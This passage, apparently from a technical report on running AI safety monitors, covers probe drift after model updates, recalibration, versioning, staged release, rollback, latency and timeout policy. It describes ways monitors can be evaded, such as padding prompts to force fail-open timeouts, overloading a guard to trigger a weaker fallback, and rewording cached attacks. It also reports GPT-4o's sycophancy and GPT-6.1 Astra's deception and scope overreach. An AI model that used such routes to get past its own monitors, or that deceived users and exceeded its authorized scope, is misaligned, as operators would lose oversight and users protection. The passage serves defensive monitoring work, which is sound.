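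The probe's task mattered almost as much as the kind of update. Large drops occurred in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for prompts that a model should refuse. For harmful requests, the median AUROC loss was only 0.024, but the median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. A probe can lose many detections at a strict threshold before AUROC falls far enough to count as a large drop.

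Shire and Kim found no AUROC drop of that size in their 18 cells. They leave the disagreement unexplained because the two studies used different models, data, tasks and amounts of training. One possible reason is that the probes read from different places. Duan's probes read the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the model begins its answer, at six fixed depths. Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens and used the layer that had worked best on the old model.

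*Represented but misread (2026)* supports this explanation. In its tests on the authorship of texts, probes that read the text itself carried over from base models to their fine-tuned versions with little loss, but fine-tuning had reorganized the activations at the position where the model forms its answer. One AUROC also fell by 0.048 when Shire and Kim switched to the last position, although that test also used newly chosen layers. Averaging over the prompt may therefore make a probe less sensitive to updates, but it also hides attacks in very long prompts, as Google found with Gemini.

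### A simulated collapse

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated updates instead of using real ones. They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from the activations of small Qwen models, then added random noise to the activations. At a noise level of 0.02, AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of mistakes were made with more than 80% confidence.

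Sahoo and colleagues describe this noise as a drift of about one degree, but it was much larger. They had scaled each list of 896 activations to a total length of 1, so a typical activation was about 0.033. Noise of 0.02 on each activation adds up to a length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which turns the whole list by roughly 31 degrees. The noise also moved each comment in a different random direction, which scrambles the classifier's ranking, whereas real updates seem to move similar prompts together. Sahoo and colleagues report a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every comment's activations, which is hard to explain because an equal shift should leave a linear classifier's ranking almost unchanged.

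They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and studies of real updates suggest that they do, but the finding about confidence is still useful. A linear classifier's confidence depends on how far a score is from the point where the classifier is undecided, and a disturbance can push a score far onto the wrong side of that point. An operator who watches average confidence for signs of trouble could therefore miss a serious failure.

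### What each remedy restores

Researchers recommend different remedies, partly because they measured different kinds of damage.

| Remedy | What the operator needs | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | stored harmless prompts | the false-positive rate |
| Realign the activations | unlabelled prompts, run through both the old and new models | most or all of the lost ranking |
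| Retrain the probe | labelled harmless and harmful prompts | nearly all of the lost ranking |
| Use portable representations | a probe designed this way from the start | nothing, but less of the ranking is lost |

Shire and Kim favour measuring the false-positive rate after every update and resetting the threshold if the rate has moved. The operator scores 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new backbone and sets the threshold to flag 1% of them, much as one would calibrate a retrained monitor. In all nine cells of the first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The operator has to store the prompts themselves, because scores from the old model can't be used to set a threshold for the new one. The prompts also have to resemble the ones used to set the original threshold.

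Resetting the threshold does not restore the old true-positive rate. The Mistral probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, it caught 79.1% with the old threshold, but also wrongly flagged many harmless prompts. With the new threshold, it caught 35.1%. Individual verdicts can still differ from those before the update, though resetting the threshold cuts the share of harmless prompts affected from at least 14% to at most 2%. The harmful prompts the probe now catches may include some it missed before.

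Duan prefers to try realignment first because it addresses the loss of ranking. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a function that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and gives the converted activations to the old probe. In Duan's trial of 216 cases, 111 probes needed repair, and realignment was enough for all of them. However, his standard was lenient, since a repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70.

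Shire and Kim found that realignment preserved AUROC but not the operating point. They tested two kinds of map on 27 updates, including their own fine-tunes. The false-positive rate ended up more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 updates with a general linear map, and in 13 with a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations. Duan does not specify how he fitted his map, so it may differ from theirs. Still, an operator who realigns a probe should expect to check the threshold afterwards.

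Sahoo and colleagues want operators to retrain the classifier at every update. Retraining works well when the ranking has worsened, and in a sample of 42 of Duan's tests it recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. It also takes the most work of any remedy, because it needs labelled examples. A retrained probe then needs a new threshold and may change many individual verdicts. In Shire and Kim's tests, the old threshold was badly wrong, but there was little AUROC to recover, and retraining changed it by a median of 0.002.

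In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) try to avoid the problem by changing the probe's input. They choose a few hundred reference prompts, called anchors, and record the model's activations for each. For a new prompt, they measure the angle between its activations and those of every anchor. The probe receives this list of angles instead of the activations, so it can work with models of different sizes.

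They tested this by fine-tuning two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC (out of 100), while probes that used angles computed across several layers lost 0.1 to 4.2. The angle-based probes kept the anchors' activations from the old model. Recomputing them with the updated model gave mixed results and was sometimes worse, even though the angles would then be unaffected by an update that rotated all the activations together.

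Moving a probe to an entirely different model is less reliable. Probes that judged whether a model's responses were unsafe had an average AUROC of 94.9 on one dataset when trained on the same model, but 86.4 when transferred from another. Transferred probes scored only 57.5 on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, although that estimate is very uncertain because the model gave few unsafe responses. A transferred probe that predicted whether a mathematical answer would be correct did no better than chance on GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on that model reached 78.7. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate generally fell more than AUROC.

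The angles also take more computing. For a model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations, comparing one position in the text with 300 anchors takes about 39 million multiplications, while a linear probe that reads every layer takes about 131,000. Even a small guard model needs far more, at billions of operations per token. A smaller loss of AUROC doesn't guarantee a stable threshold, so an operator who uses portable representations still has to measure the false-positive rate after each update.

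All these repairs rely on the update and the stored prompts being trustworthy. Shire and Kim show that an attacker who controls either one can weaken a probe's detection.

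## Versions, staged release and rollback for a safety monitor

An operator who changes a probe's threshold after a backbone update creates a new version of the monitor, even though the probe's weights stay the same. It needs its own version number, tests before it goes live, and a way to roll back to the previous version if it performs worse.

### One number for the whole bundle

Each version number for a safety monitor should identify the whole release bundle, including the threshold and the exact backbone that a probe reads, not just the weights.

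Suppose a company replaces release 7 of a probe with release 8, which scores harmless prompts 1 point lower. The engineers lower the threshold by 1 to match. Release 8 then turns out to miss a kind of attack, and somebody rolls the servers back to "version 7". If "version 7" refers only to the weights, the servers load the old weights but keep the new threshold, which is 1 too low for them.

| What is running | Weights | Threshold | Harmless prompts flagged |
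|---|---|---|---|
| Release 7 | 7 | 2.33 | 1% |
| Release 8 | 8 | 1.33 | 1% |
| After the partial rollback | 7 | 1.33 | 9.2% |

The figures assume the same bell curve of scores as the earlier backbone update example. The partial rollback raises the false-positive rate as much as that update did, but a checksum would still confirm that the servers had loaded the right weights.

In a guard model, the prompt can matter as much as the weights. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe the guard that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents, AI systems that can use tools and take actions. It checks each request before the agent sees it and each response before the user does. The guard is an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it learns what an agent is for from lists of allowed and blocked requests in its prompt. Instructions and policy make up about 93% of the tokens it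 reads. Pal and colleagues tested the same model with five versions of that text:

| Text given to the model | Messages wrongly allowed | Messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| A list of what to allow | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| A list of what to block | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 2.0% | 8.2% |

A version number for the weights would be the same in all five rows. It would also be the same for all of Uber's agents at any moment, because they share one model and differ only in their lists.

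Uber therefore gives each agent's policy its own version and records that version with every verdict. Engineers edit the lists in one place, and the software copies them into a "snapshot" that the guard enforces. Later edits don't affect the snapshot. To change a policy already in use, engineers clone it, edit the clone and submit it for testing.

A version number for the policy alone would have the opposite weakness, since it would stay the same if Uber replaced the model or stored its weights in fewer bits. Uber also keeps a central list of common attacks that every agent refers to, so it can respond quickly to a new attack by adding one entry. But if agents always use the latest copy of the list, one new entry can change verdicts for every agent without changing any agent's version number.

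An operator can avoid these gaps by listing the checksum of every part in a file and using that file's checksum as the version number. A change to any part then produces a new version number.

### From candidate to full release

A careful release has five steps:

1. **Offline gate.** Engineers run the candidate on stored examples with known answers. An automatic check rejects it if it misses any of the limits they set in advance.
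2. **Shadow run.** The candidate scores live traffic while the current version keeps making the decisions. Engineers count the disagreements and read a sample.
3. **Canary.** The candidate makes the decisions for a small share of users, perhaps 1%.
4. **Full release.** The operator raises that share in stages until the candidate handles everything.
5. **Retained predecessor.** The operator keeps the old bundle ready to load.

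The bundle has to stay the same throughout the release. If an engineer adjusts the threshold after the shadow run, the adjusted monitor is a new candidate and goes back to the gate. Uber uses one snapshot from the shadow run to full release and requires an independent human review before any policy takes effect. It distributes snapshots as configuration, so engineers can change one agent's policy without redeploying the servers all the agents share.

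In a shadow run, both versions classify the same prompts, so engineers can list exactly which verdicts would change. The new verdicts first take effect in the canary, so engineers can't see their consequences until then. For example, users may rephrase refused requests, or the weaker model that handles flagged requests may become overloaded.

Neither stage shows which version is right when the two disagree. Pal and colleagues warn against treating agreement with the current policy as the truth. Uber uses a stronger model to judge unlabeled live exchanges against the agent's policy, without giving it the guard's verdict. People then check the cases where the judge and guard disagree, plus a sample where they agree, because both models can make the same mistake.

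### Three test pools

Uber's offline gate uses three pools of examples. The golden pool contains clear cases that every version should get right. The adversarial pool contains jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), other attacks and difficult borderline requests. The production pool is a sample of live traffic. A candidate has to meet preset thresholds on all three pools, as well as thresholds for reliability and response time.

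If the gate averaged the results instead, a gain in one pool could hide a loss in another. In Uber's figures, using both lists instead of the revised list of what to allow cut the share of messages wrongly allowed from 4.7% to 2.0% but raised the share wrongly blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. Overall accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 94.9%. A gate that tested only attacks would have approved the change, while one that also limited wrong blocks to 4% would have rejected it.

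Requiring a candidate to meet every threshold can block a good one, because test results vary by chance. If a good candidate has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Engineers may then rerun the tests until the candidate passes, but that would also let bad candidates through. Using larger test pools is better because it makes each result less noisy.

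A change also can't be tested on the examples that prompted it. Uber splits its examples before anyone starts work on a revision, and keeps near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign on the same side of the split. It limits how many examples come from one source, so that one persistent user can't dominate the production pool.

The benchmark behind the table of five prompts still has one weakness, which is that Pal and colleagues based its labels on the same lists of allowed requests that the guard enforces. If a list wrongly left out a legitimate request, the guard would block the request and the benchmark would count the block as correct. Somebody has to check the policy itself, which is one reason for the human review.

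### What a canary can detect

Suppose the old version of a monitor flags 1.0% of harmless prompts and the new one flags 1.2%. In a canary of 100,000 prompts, the old rate would produce about 1,000 wrong flags. That number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31.

The new version produces about 1,200 wrong flags. The extra 200 exceed six standard deviations, so the rise is easy to detect. A service with 10 million prompts a day could collect this much data in one day from 1% of its traffic.

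This calculation assumes that the operator knows the old rate precisely. If the operator instead compares the canary with an equally large group of users on the old version, both counts vary, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 45. An increase of 200 still stands out, but much less clearly if flags come in runs, as they may when a refused user keeps trying. With runs of ten, the standard deviation for the canary alone rises from 31 to about 100. Operators can reduce this problem by counting each flagged user once.

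A monitor that rarely flags anything needs a larger canary. Detecting a one-fifth rise in wrong flags at three standard deviations takes enough prompts for the old version to produce about 225 wrong flags. That is 22,500 prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but 450,000 at 0.05%.

A canary is almost useless for measuring recall. Suppose attacks are rarer than in the earlier examples, at one prompt in 100,000. The canary then contains about one attack. If the new version's recall has fallen from 90% to 60%, the expected number of attacks caught falls from 0.9 to 0.6, which is too small a change to detect.

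Waiting longer doesn't help much. In a full day, the whole service would receive about 100 attacks and catch 30 fewer of them. But it would also produce about 100,000 wrong flags, with a standard deviation of about 315, so a drop of 30 would be too small to detect unless somebody labelled the traffic.

### Testing recall on prepared attacks

Engineers therefore have to measure recall on attacks they have prepared. A monitor that misses 1% of such attacks has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a test (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if a monitor catches all 300, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. With zero misses in n attacks, this limit is about 3/n. With one miss in 300, the limit is about 1.6%, and with three misses it is about 2.6%.

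The limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and an attacker can look for one unlike anything in the collection. The limit also holds only if the attacks are independent. If the 300 prompts are 10 attacks with 30 rewordings each, and the monitor treats every rewording like the original, the test has only 10 independent results and the limit rises to about 26%.

Testing against a collection of known attacks is still the best way to find regressions. OpenAI reported when it released GPT-6 Astra that it had tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and run new rounds of automated attacks. Both kinds of test also work for a monitor. Old attacks show whether known vulnerabilities are still fixed, and new ones give some idea of how the system handles unfamiliar attacks.

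Engineers can send some of the prepared attacks through the canary servers. This also tests the routing and configuration, which an offline test leaves out. Both went wrong at Anthropic in 2025.

### When it is safe to go back

Rollback means returning to an earlier release bundle. It is the quickest remedy for a bad release because engineers don't have to understand a fault before they remove it. But the old version was safe under the conditions at the time, and those may have changed.

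| What has changed since the old version was live | What a rollback does | What the operator can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside the bundle | restores the old verdicts, apart from small effects of batching | |
| The backbone | applies the old probe to activations it wasn't fitted to | roll back both, or re-set the old probe's threshold and test it again |
| Attackers have learned a way past the old version | opens that way again | add a fix to the old version and test the result |
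| The company's policy | enforces the old policy | correct the new version |

Rolling back also requires the complete old bundle and servers that can still run it. A company that has deleted an old library or retired a type of chip may be unable to roll back.

The backbone is the most awkward dependency. Suppose a company releases a new main model with a new probe, and two days later the probe is flagging far too much. The old probe would be stale on the new model. The company could bring back the old model as well, but then every user would lose the new one because of a fault in the monitor. Or it could recalibrate the old probe's threshold on the new model, but nobody would have tested that bundle. Rolling back the main model causes the same problem, since the new probe was fitted to the model being withdrawn. Companies should test a probe and its backbone as a pair and keep the previous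 pair available. A guard model avoids most of this trouble because it reads text rather than the main model's activations.

A known attack can also rule out a rollback. If Anthropic had returned to the classifier it replaced after the Amazon report on Claude Fable 5, users would have seen fewer wrong flags on coding requests, but the reported technique would have worked again. Engineers can instead copy the old bundle and add a narrow fix. With a system like Uber's, they could clone the previous snapshot and add one entry to its list of blocked requests. The result is a new version, so it must still pass the gate.

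The operator can test the previous version it has kept whenever the backbone changes or somebody reports a new attack, and mark that version as unfit for use if it fails. An engineer who has to roll back quickly then shouldn't have to work out whether it is still fit for use.

Even a sound rollback can't undo the monitor's earlier mistakes, which may have led the service to release dangerous answers or suspend innocent users. If the logs record which version produced each verdict, engineers can at least find the affected cases and review them.

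### GPT-4o's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' response.

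The gate missed the fault because nobody had built a test for it. The trial with users may have made matters worse, since people often like being flattered. An operator who judges a safety monitor's canary release by the number of complaints could make a similar mistake and prefer the version that misses more attacks.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, but the update had already reached everyone. A slower rollout would have given staff time to react while fewer people were affected.

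OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. It worked because the previous version was still available and acceptable. The prompt change was quicker, but it was also a new release, made under pressure, with a different combination of weights and prompt from the one OpenAI had launched.

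Afterwards OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of an outage.

### Cloudflare's feature file

A bot detector is the closest of these cases to a safety monitor. Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites, and a machine-learning model scores each request to help customers block automated visitors. On November 18, 2025, a faulty file for this model stopped most of the network's core traffic. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

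The file listed the model's features, which are the traits of a request that the model uses to make a prediction. Software rebuilt the file every few minutes and sent it to the whole network so the detector could keep up with new kinds of bots. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the file then began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past a limit of 200.

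Cloudflare's newer servers crashed and returned error pages. The older ones kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a bot, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real visitors. If a safety monitor uses high scores to mean danger, the same fault would let every attack through without producing an error.

The feature file was part of the detector's release bundle, but Cloudflare checked it less strictly than it would have checked a file from a customer. It has since promised to check both equally strictly. Cloudflare had good reason to update the file quickly, because attackers change their methods quickly, but these checks would add little delay. Software can count features and look for duplicates in well under a second, and Cloudflare could try each new file on a few servers for a minute before sending it everywhere.

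The fault was harder to diagnose because the database change was gradual. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each new file could be good or bad depending on where the query ran. The network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted separately, happened to go down at the same time. They might have seen the pattern sooner if each file had carried a version number that was recorded with every error.

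An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic. It took the engineers until 14:24 to stop the software that was making new files and confirm that an old file worked. By 14:30 they had sent the old file to the whole network, and most traffic was flowing again. The rollback itself took about six minutes, after almost three hours of investigation. If the software had kept running, another bad file could have replaced the good one within five minutes, so an operator that retrains or reconfigures a monitor automatically also needs a way to stop new versions from going out.

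### GPT-6.1 Astra stops at the gate

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorized and the other of how it reported its actions. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) adds that OpenAI saw high levels of deception and that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back.

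The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI did not let this improvement outweigh the two regressions. A gate that requires a candidate to meet every threshold has the same effect. The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update. In May 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they did not directly block launches, but sixteen months later it withheld a model partly because of deception.

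Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra before release made the reversal easy, because no customer relied on it yet and its predecessor was still in service. Users waited a few weeks longer for an improved model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Astra release, is dated November 17.

OpenAI had designed the tests, set the passing standard and made the decision itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A similar conflict of interest can arise inside a company when the team that builds a monitor also decides whether it is ready. Uber limits this risk by restricting the software that suggests changes to its guard's policies. The software can only write drafts, and can't change the labels on test examples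 or approve its own suggestions.

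## Predictable response time and consistent verdicts as separate requirements

Uber's release gate limits a guard's response time as well as its wrong verdicts, because users wait for each check. Engineers often call both requirements reliability, but a guard can meet one and fail the other. A guard that allowed everything would answer almost instantly, and one that was always right would be useless in a chat service if it took a minute. Some common ways to speed up a service also change its verdicts.

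### The slowest requests

Tail latency is the response time of a service's slowest requests, usually given as the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish. An average doesn't show how slow these requests are. One version of the guard in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median response time of 41 milliseconds and an average of 53, but its 99th percentile was 326, so one request in 100 took at least about eight times as long as the median. A request can be slow because it waits in a queue, another program is using the same machine, or the input is long.

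Slow calls become a common problem when a task needs many calls. If 1% of calls are slow and a task needs 100 of them, the chance that at least one is slow is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

When a large web service needs answers from 100 servers to complete a request, it has to wait for the slowest one. An AI agent that uses tools 50 times, with a check before and after each use, also needs 100 calls, but it makes them one after another. An extra third of a second may not matter in a task that takes several minutes. Slow checks matter much more if the service gives up on them, because some steps then go unchecked. If one call in 100 were slow, 63% of tasks would include at least one unchecked step, compared with 1% if only one call in 10,000 were slow.

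The same arithmetic applies to wrong flags. Over 100 checks, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 63% of harmless tasks at least once. Both calculations assume that the calls are independent. Checks on the same task probably tend to give the same verdict, so the real figure for wrong flags is likely lower.

tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a blog post about running guard models, advises engineers to run independent checks in parallel, so that the user waits for the slowest check and not for the sum of them all. This shortens the wait but doesn't remove the tail. With three parallel checks that are each slow 1% of the time, about 3% of requests are slow.

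### How a time limit affects verdicts

A limit on response time rules out some monitors, including some that catch more attacks. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives a typical limit of 50 milliseconds for guard models that screen a prompt before the main model starts. Pal and colleagues wanted Uber's guard to answer in under 100 milliseconds. Models that they reached through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs could not do this consistently because of network and serving delays, so they compared models that Uber could run itself:

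| Model | Median response time | Harmless requests approved | Attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (the one Uber uses) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |

The fastest model would have blocked a third to a half of harmless requests. Qwen3-VL-30B would have wrongly blocked a few more requests than the model Uber chose, but let through about half as many attacks. It was too slow for Uber's time limit, so the limit partly determined which attacks get through.

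A larger model can be faster than a smaller one. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, and it responded faster than models a quarter of its size.

### What engineers can measure

Software can record the response time of every request and raise an alarm within minutes, without anyone reading the requests. Crashes are just as easy to count. Bloomberg (2025), for example, has a 99.9% target for a language-model service and counts every call as a success unless the server returns an error code. Counting wrong verdicts is harder because someone has to decide what the right verdicts were, usually by labelling a sample.

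| | Response time | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers need to measure it | a clock | labels |
| How much traffic they can measure | all of it | usually a sample |
| When they notice a problem | within minutes | days or weeks later, or never |
| Who looks for weaknesses | few people, unless a slow check helps them | attackers |
| What extra machines do | shorten queues | nothing |

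Engineers can measure consistency, like churn, without labels by sending the same stored prompts through the service every hour and counting the verdicts that change.

Averages also mean less for verdicts than for response times. A user who waits two seconds once and a fraction of a second every other time loses little, but if a monitor lets through instructions for making a weapon, its correct verdicts on a thousand other prompts don't undo the harm. Google's handbook points out that a constant low rate of failures and an occasional complete outage can produce the same number of errors but affect a business very differently. Similarly, a monitor that misses a random 5% of attacks can have the same miss rate as one that misses every attack written as a riddle, but attackers can always get past the second monitor by writing riddles.

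### An error budget for missed attacks

An error budget is the number of failures allowed before new releases stop. tianpan.co's *SLOs for Non-Deterministic Systems* (2026) proposes a budget for AI systems of 0.1% of cases for safety violations, and looser budgets for other failures, such as 5% for factual errors.

There are good reasons to set a limit on how many attacks a monitor may miss. Every monitor misses some, so an operator who refuses to set a limit is still accepting some misses. A stated limit also gives engineers a reason to stop adding features and work on the monitor.

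The budget has to be a share of attacks, however, not of all traffic. In the invented service with 10 million harmless prompts and 1,000 attacks a day, attacks make up 0.01% of prompts. A monitor that missed all of them would use a tenth of a budget set at 0.1% of all traffic. A budget of 0.1% of attacks would allow one miss a day, far stricter than current monitors can meet. Google's probe for Gemini missed at least 3% of every kind of attack in its tests.

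The case against a budget is that it treats failures as interchangeable, one-time events. An attack that worked once will keep working until somebody fixes the monitor, even after the budget resets for a new quarter. Engineers can also count only the missed attacks they find, so a team that stopped looking would seem to have plenty of budget left.

These objections are hard to answer for live traffic. An operator can still set limits for events that software can count, such as late verdicts and unchecked requests, and for the share of prepared attacks that a new version may miss. A confirmed attack on the live service should lead to a fix, even if there have been few that quarter.

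### What faster serving does to verdicts

Engineers have standard techniques for reducing tail latency, most of which they developed for services where every server gives the same answer.

A service can reduce slow responses by sending duplicate requests. If a server hasn't responded within the time that 95% of requests take, the service sends a copy to a second server and uses whichever response arrives first. This adds only about 5% more work. If each server is slow 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are slow only once in 10,000 requests. However, the two servers may be running different batch sizes, chips or, during a staged release, versions of the monitor, so the verdict on a borderline prompt can depend on which server is faster. To avoid this, the service can send both copies to servers with the same release bundle and hardware, and recheck scores near the threshold. It can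 also let some of the slower copies finish and compare the verdicts, which measures how often they differ with little extra computation.

Dynamic batching means waiting briefly for several requests and processing them together. *Serving DNNs like Clockwork* (Gujarati, Alzayat and colleagues, 2020) reports that an image classifier took 2.61 milliseconds to process one image and 15.67 milliseconds to process a batch of 16, or about 1 millisecond per image. Batching helps a busy server keep up, but if the server picks the batch size according to load, scores can shift slightly as load changes.

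Caching stores a verdict and reuses it when the same input comes back. Of all these techniques, it improves consistency the most. If someone sends the borderline attack that gets past a monitor at one in ten of the batch sizes it meets, and sends it 20 times, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 88% without a cache but only 10% with one, because every repeat gets the first verdict. The attacker can get around this by changing a word. Caching also means that an attack that gets through the first time will get through every time until the entry expires. Engineers have to store each verdict under the full input and the version number of the release bundle. If they stored it under the user's last message alone, "now give me the next step" would get the same verdict in a conversation about baking and one about explosives. If they left out the version number, the cache would keep returning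 old verdicts after an update.

Load shedding means turning away some requests during an overload so that the others finish on time. If the service turns away the whole request, the user sees an error message and nothing goes unchecked. Answering without the safety check is much riskier. Operators may be tempted to do this because they often give the guard less spare capacity than the main model, according to tianpan.co, so the guard runs out first. An attacker could then switch off the check by sending a flood of traffic. A milder version of the same problem can arise in a two-stage system like Anthropic's. Raising the probe's threshold at busy times would shorten the guard model's queue, but it would also let through some attacks that the guard would have caught, and the same prompt could get different verdicts depending on load.

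Another option is to switch to a smaller, faster model when the usual one is overloaded. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested how much the choice of model matters. Their guard stops programmers from pasting passwords and confidential data into AI coding tools, and it follows a policy written in plain language. They gave the same policy to four models and tested them on 927 artificial prompts:

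| Model | Sensitive prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (the usual model) | 96.5% | 3.0% | 669 ms |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% | 350 ms |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% | 864 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% | 372 ms |

Switching to Llama would save about 300 milliseconds but raise the miss rate from 3.5% to 35.9%. Ministral is slightly faster than Llama and much more accurate, though it still misses about three times as many sensitive prompts as the usual model. A fallback model therefore needs its own tests, its own threshold if it has one, and its own version number in the logs. Engineers should also test it on attacks, because an attacker may be able to trigger the fallback by causing an overload.

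### When no verdict arrives in time

A timeout limits how long the service waits for a verdict. When the time runs out, the service can fail open (let the request through) or fail closed (block it).

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, and 0.5% of its checks time out regardless of what the prompt contains. If the service fails open, it misses all the attacks that time out and 5% of the rest:

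0.5% + 99.5% × 5% = 5.475%.

If it fails closed, it blocks all the harmless prompts that time out and 1% of the rest:

0.5% + 99.5% × 1% = 1.495%.

| | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No timeouts | 5% | 1% |
| Fail open | 5.475% | 0.995% |
| Fail closed | 4.975% | 1.495% |

Although the percentages look similar, 5 attacks and 50,000 harmless prompts time out each day in the invented service. Failing closed blocks them all, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack is more than 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block. That may be true when an attack seeks help with biological weapons, but hardly when it seeks rude language.

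Timeouts also add up over long tasks. If each of an agent's tasks needs 100 checks, and each check has a 0.5% chance of timing out, failing closed would interrupt 39% of the tasks. Retrying each check that times out once would cut this to about 0.25%, as long as the retry is no more likely to time out than the first attempt.

Park and colleagues chose to fail closed because a leaked password can't be taken back, whereas a wrong block only annoys a programmer. Their guard waits up to 10 seconds by default, and 95% of its checks finish within about a quarter of that time, so timeouts should be rare. Even when the model responds in time, the guard blocks the prompt if it can't find a verdict in the response. About 10% of the responses in their test were not in the required format, so the software had to extract the verdict another way. If it had blocked all those prompts instead, it might have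 stopped about one harmless prompt in ten.

A post on tianpan.co argues that in many services nobody has made this choice deliberately, and that the result depends on how a programmer happened to handle errors. The post recommends choosing separately for each part of a product, counting every unchecked request, and setting an alarm for when the number rises. A service could also take a middle course and send requests it had no time to check to a less capable model, as Anthropic already does with flagged requests on some subjects.

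### Timeouts on long inputs

The calculation above assumes that timeouts are independent of the prompt. In practice, a monitor takes longer to process a long prompt, so long prompts are likely to time out more often.

Suppose 1% of prompts are very long and half of those time out, while no others do. The overall timeout rate is still 0.5%, so a chart of timeouts would look the same. But if the service fails open, it now misses 52.5% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. An attacker who discovers this can paste a few hundred pages of harmless text around every request. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 89%.

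If the service fails closed, it blocks 50.5% of harmless prompts of that length. Most users wouldn't notice, but programmers who paste in whole files would find the product nearly unusable. Failing closed also lets an attacker who can overload the monitor lock out every user. tianpan.co describes a related attack from published research, in which adding about 30 characters to a request made the guard model Llama Guard 3 wrongly flag it more than 97% of the time. Someone who added those characters to a shared prompt template could block everyone who used it.

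Operators can reduce the problem by allowing more time for longer prompts and by setting a maximum length that the monitor can always process in time. The service should refuse a longer prompt before the main model sees it, and tell the user why. Engineers also need to chart timeouts by prompt length, because this kind of clustering doesn't show up in the overall rate.

### Microsoft's content filter

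Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, with a filter that checks prompts and replies for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter is down or too slow to check a reply, the request "still completes without content filtering".

The response arrives with a success code, and a field inside it contains the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises customers to have their applications check for this error. An application that looked only at the success code would show the unchecked reply, and a reliability target like Bloomberg's would count the request as a success. An application that checks for the error before showing the text can discard the reply, so each customer can choose to fail closed.

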